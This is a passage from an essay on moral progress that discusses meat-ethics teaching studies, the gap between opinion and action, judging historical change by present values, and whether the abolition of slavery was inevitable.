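Students could also watch a film with footage of factory farms, and all the teachers in the meat group were vegetarians, so the argument may not explain the whole effect. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer showed the film to only half the students in a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases among students who saw the film, and from 30% to 25% among those who did not, a drop that was barely statistically significant. The teachers' own diets made no detectable difference.

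In the first study, students' opinions about meat were only weakly related to what they bought. Brown found a similar gap in the eighteenth century, when many people were horrified by the slave trade and did nothing about it. Argument probably works best on people who already half accept the conclusion and can act on it with little effort, such as by choosing a different meal. Testimony and experience can make a conflict harder to ignore, as they did for the relatives of gay people. But enslaved people knew what was wrong with slavery long before Parliament inquired into it. People also need enough power to get a hearing, and more to change the law.

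### Judging change by present values

When we call these changes corrections, we are judging them by our current values. Fitzhugh would have called abolition a mistake, and if his values had spread, historians might now write about the abolitionists the way we write about him. The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky placed England's crusade against slavery "among the three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations, but he was judging it by values that the crusade had helped to make popular.

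A shift in public opinion doesn't show whether the new view is better, which is easy to see when opinion reverses. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then slipped to 65% in May 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 55% to 37%. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage will disagree about whether the rise or the fall was progress, and the trend can't settle the disagreement.

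We could instead judge a change by how it came about. Anderson trusts a change of mind more when it follows from hearing people whom the powerful had ignored. That standard is also a value, though people who disagree about much else may share it. Fitzhugh, who thought most people need masters, had little reason to accept it.

Judging slavery's defenders by standards they accepted themselves is less circular than judging them by modern values. Henry admitted that he could not justify owning slaves. Those who said that traders rescued prisoners of war were wrong about where many captives came from, and Calhoun's census figures were arithmetically wrong. A good deal of the case for slavery fails by its defenders' own standards, though much of Fitzhugh's argument does not.

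### Whether abolition had to happen

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. According to Wyman-McCarthy, MacAskill draws on Brown's history and sees the years after the American Revolution as a time when values could have gone several ways. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Brown, says that a lasting campaign to ban slavery began only once in history. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent attempts. Similarly, if internal critique reliably exposed value errors, we might expect many slave-owning societies to have turned against slavery on their own.

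Brown himself is more guarded. He denies that modernisation would have produced abolition automatically, and he thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, but he doesn't call abolition unlikely. He also says no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. This is hard to reconcile with Haiti, where enslaved people had won their freedom decades before Britain's act of 1833.

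The campaign began only once, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Britain then pressed other countries to give up the slave trade and we can't know what they would have done if left alone. If Brown is right that many people thought slavery wrong long before anyone organised against it, chance may have affected when people acted more than whether they saw the error. Critics may have recognised the error many times, in many societies, but lacked the power to do anything about it. Others, like Patrick Henry, could have freed at least their own slaves and chose not to.
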